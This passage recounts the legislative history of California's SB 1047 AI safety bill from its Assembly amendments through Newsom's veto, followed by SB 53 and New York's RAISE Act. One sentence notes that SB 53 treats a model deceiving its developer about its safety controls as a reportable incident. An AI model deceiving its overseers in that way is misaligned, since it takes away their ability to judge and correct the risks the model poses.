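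### Whether a state should write the rules

The industry coalition argued in April that AI developers needed one national standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was already writing testing guidelines, and terms such as "hazardous capability" had no equivalent in federal policy. Wiener answered in his May letter that Congress had not acted and that he would be very happy with a binding federal law, which would probably override his own. The bill did create separate state duties, so the objection did not rest on a misreading, but its strength depended on whether Congress was likely to pass a law soon.

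Y Combinator warned in June that the bill would drive AI companies out of California because developers elsewhere would not be subject to it. Wiener replied on 1 July that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Ball had written in February that he could not tell whether the bill covered models from outside California, and Mowshowitz had also left the question open.

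### Supporters and others who wanted a stronger bill

Some people worried about an AI catastrophe thought the bill was too weak. Mowshowitz reported that Akash Wasil and Holly Elmore said it had little enforcement power, and that Guido Reichstadter wanted to shut down all corporate work on the most advanced models. Mowshowitz supported the bill but feared that its narrow enforcement rules and protection for good-faith errors would make it hard for the state to win a case.

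Jessica Taylor thought the bill's safety standard was so strict that no developer could honestly meet it. She said legislators should either drop the bill or openly ban training covered models.

Wiener told the AI community on 20 May that he had rejected stronger measures, including state licenses for large models, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public. The Future of Life Institute, a registered supporter, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that CalCompute should not depend on private donations, because the money would probably come from the large companies the bill was meant to regulate.

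## From the Assembly to the veto

SB 1047 reached the Assembly on 22 May 2024, the day after the Senate vote. The Legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, so the bill had a little over three months to pass three committees, the full Assembly and a second vote in the Senate. The official history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists five rounds of Assembly amendments, as many as in the Senate.

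### Committee votes and the June and July amendments

The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill first. Wiener thanked its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and her staff for "working very intensively on this bill", according to CalMatters. The committee passed it 8–0 on 18 June, with its three Republicans not voting. On 2 July the Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1, with two members not voting, according to LegiScan. The no vote was the first against the bill in any committee. The Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on 7 August and passed it 11–3 with amendments on 15 August.

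In June, Wiener added the $100 million minimum training cost he had promised after the Senate vote, in addition to the computing threshold. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million if chips rented for about $1.44 an hour. If rental prices fell below that, a developer could exceed the computing threshold and still be outside the bill.

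The final bill dropped the performance test. Instead, it required the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The amendments also divided responsibility for modified models. The Senate version left the original developer responsible however much another company retrained the model. Wiener first shifted responsibility to the second company once its retraining used 25 percent of the original computing power, then replaced that share with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two limits are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but the fixed figure is 3 percent of the computing power used to train a 10^27 model, so a company retraining a very large model would have become responsible after much less retraining.

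An August amendment added a second condition, that the retraining cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the new minimum would have mattered only if the hourly rental price fell below about 48 cents. It mainly gave startups a figure they could check without counting operations. It did not address Jeremy Howard's objection about cheap retraining, because the original developer kept its duties for models retrained that cheaply.

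The final bill also dropped two of the Senate version's central terms, the "hazardous capability" test and the limited duty exemption. It regulated the risk that a model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", and it gave every developer of a covered model the same duties. It no longer barred developers from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They could train and test such a model but could not release it or use it for anything else. Scott Alexander had asked for roughly this change in the spring.

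Some of the changes added requirements for developers. From 2026, each would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Each would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the attorney general.

### Anthropic's proposals and the August amendments

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, wrote to the Assembly on 23 July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to do much less policing of precautions beforehand and to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe, with courts considering the quality of a company's safety plan. It also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division. The Appropriations Committee adopted several of these ideas in the amendments it approved on 15 August.

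The Senate version required developers to certify their compliance, and any claim to the limited duty exemption, under penalty of perjury. The final bill instead required them to submit a statement of compliance to the attorney general, and a false statement could lead only to civil penalties. Since the perjury clause had never covered honest mistakes, Wiener gave up little by removing it, and opponents could no longer say that the bill would send engineers to prison.

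The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and split its work between the attorney general, who would receive the reports, and the Government Operations Agency, which would write the regulations. Wiener later told senators that the bill would "rely on an existing agency instead of a new agency". The final bill did rely on an existing agency, but it also created a Board of Frontier Models inside that agency, and the board would have to approve the regulations before they could take effect.

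The final bill weakened enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Under the Senate version, the attorney general could seek civil penalties from a developer with an inadequate safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt. The final bill allowed the largest penalties, which were tied to the cost of training, only when a violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Before then, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply.

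The last major change was to the legal standard. The Senate version required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause one of the listed harms, so the developer had to be confident that the harm would not happen. The final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which a developer could meet by taking the precautions a sensible company would take, even if the harm happened anyway. This required less of developers than the May text, and it was easier for their lawyers to understand because courts already apply the standard in injury lawsuits.

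On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He said the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but no other leading developer had been as favorable.

### Opposition from OpenAI and members of Congress

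OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came out against the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon also argued that the federal government should set the rules for AI risks that affected national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any particular provision. He repeated that a company could not avoid the bill by leaving the state.

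Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that the bill focused on extreme scenarios rather than harms AI was already causing, that the standards and tests that developers would need were not ready, and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models.

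The letter was dated the same day as the Appropriations Committee's vote, so it mainly addressed the earlier text. But the amendments did not deal with the letter's central complaint. A developer would still have had to decide what counted as adequate testing for a catastrophe before government scientists had settled on a method.

The letter also made a veto politically easier for Newsom, a Democrat. The bill's author and nearly all its supporters in the Legislature belonged to his party, but he could now side with prominent Democrats who opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, announced her opposition a day later.

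### The Assembly vote of 28 August

Senator Wiener was on the Assembly floor when the bill came up on the afternoon of 28 August, but an Assembly member had to present it, and Steve Bennett, a Democrat, did so. According to CalMatters, Bennett called it "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with" and said that all it did was make companies do their own due diligence. Bennett's description left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the rules for computing clusters, much as Wiener's speech in May had left out most of the Senate version.

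Other members also argued for the bill, unlike in the Senate in May. Devon Mathis, a Republican, said large technology companies should follow some kind of rule and warned about failures of power grids and water systems. Jim Wood, a Democrat, admitted he knew very little about AI. He said lobbyists had urged some of his colleagues to wait for Congress, and he replied that after California protected patients from surprise medical bills, the federal government took another five years to do the same.

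News reports and press releases gave different counts for the Assembly vote. That evening, LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported 41–9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15. The official count is 48–16, recorded by name in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024).

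The figure of 41–9 was probably the count when the clerk closed the roll. Assembly members can add their votes later the same day if the result does not change, and many did so that afternoon. The presiding officer announced a vote of 55–0 on the bill just before SB 1047, which concerned tribal housing, but the Journal lists 77–0. He announced 42–0 on another bill, and its final count was 76–0. If 41–9 was the announced count, SB 1047 had exactly the 41 votes it needed when the roll closed, and 14 members added their votes afterwards, seven for and seven against.

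The official count, 48–16, is the figure to use. Wiener's figure of 49–15 also totals 64 votes but puts one member on the other side. The Journal prints the vote changes that the Assembly allowed, including one by Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, on a nursing education bill that day, but it prints none for SB 1047. Wiener's office may have worked from a provisional list or miscounted.

Members of both parties voted against the bill. Of the 62 Democrats, 46 voted yes, seven voted no and nine did not vote. Of the 17 Republicans, two voted yes (Mathis and Marie Waldron), nine voted no and six did not vote. The three Republicans who had withheld their votes in the privacy committee in June, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, all voted no. Irwin, who had voted yes in that committee, also voted no, according to Open States.

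Thirteen of the 15 members who did not vote on SB 1047 have recorded votes on the bills immediately before and after it, so they could have added a vote on SB 1047 too. Seven of them were Democrats. Some may have been undecided or uninterested, but not voting was convenient for a Democrat who did not want to offend either Wiener or the technology industry.

### The Senate votes again

The bill returned to the Senate on 29 August for concurrence. Wiener summarized the Assembly's changes in a few sentences, and nobody else spoke. The presiding officer announced 29 ayes and nine noes, according to CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, and Wiener's office used those numbers in its press release. The official history lists the vote as 30–9, so one aye was evidently added after the announcement.

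In May the Senate had voted 32–1, with seven senators not voting. In August nine senators voted no and, by the official count, only one did not vote. At most one of those nine had voted no in May and at most seven had not voted, so at least one had voted for the bill in May.

The totals fit a party-line split. The Senate had nine Republicans by then, and at least ten other bills that day also drew exactly nine noes. Several of those votes were 31–9, which matches the number of Democrats and Republicans in the chamber. If the nine votes against SB 1047 came from the nine Republicans, one was from Marie Alvarado-Gil, who had still been a Democrat at the May vote. The other eight had cast at most one no vote between them then. In that case, the bill lost almost no Democratic support in the Senate, and Republicans who had let it pass in the spring now opposed it.

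SB 942, Becker's bill on labeling AI-generated content, is again a useful comparison because it went through the same chambers on the same days in August. The last row gives the totals announced on the floor.

| Vote | SB 1047 | SB 942 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32–1 | 32–1 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48–16 | 73–0 |
| Senate concurrence, 29 August | 29–9 | 34–2 |

The opposition was specific to SB 1047, the target of the letters and campaigns since June. Legislators were still willing to regulate AI after the summer. They passed Becker's bill easily, and Newsom signed it in September.

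### The veto

The Legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

He also objected that the bill's strict rules applied regardless of how people used a model. They applied whether or not a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and they covered even basic functions if a large model performed them. Howard and Andrew Ng had made a similar argument before the summer.

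Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. But he wanted any law to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing. He asked a group of experts to help the state work out rules on that basis.

Newsom's objection that the bill left out smaller models was partly a consequence of the amendments. Wiener had narrowed the bill after critics objected that its performance test could reach startups. Covering smaller models would have revived that complaint, unless the law regulated particular uses.

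Wiener answered the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office. He said that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, since a law can miss dangerous small models and still burden harmless uses of large ones. Wiener made a stronger complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be changed. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence, given the researchers who had helped write it, and warned that companies' voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable.

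The Legislature did not override the veto. An override requires two-thirds of each chamber, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill's final totals would have been enough in the Senate but six votes short in the Assembly, and Democrats would have had to defy a governor of their own party. The Legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Senate staff prepared another floor analysis, dated 10 October, but the last entry in the Legislature's history of the bill still lists consideration of the veto as pending.

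### Later laws in California and New York

Newsom's expert group included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener used the report's recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

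SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents can include a model deceiving its developer about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and revives CalCompute.

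The Senate's version of SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53. It would have barred developers from training or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 has no such ban and creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

SB 53 also has smaller penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The Senate version of SB 1047 allowed 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation, or about $14 million for a model that cost $140 million to train. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it requires developers to publish their protocols, while the 2024 bill mainly required them to give copies to the state.

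New York followed with the RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, the version its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The signed act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and provided for a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

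SB 1047's final text relied on auditors hired by developers to check their work. In 2025, California Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which originally called for the attorney general to designate private organizations that could certify AI models as safe. Certification would have given a developer a defense if someone later sued over harm the model had caused.
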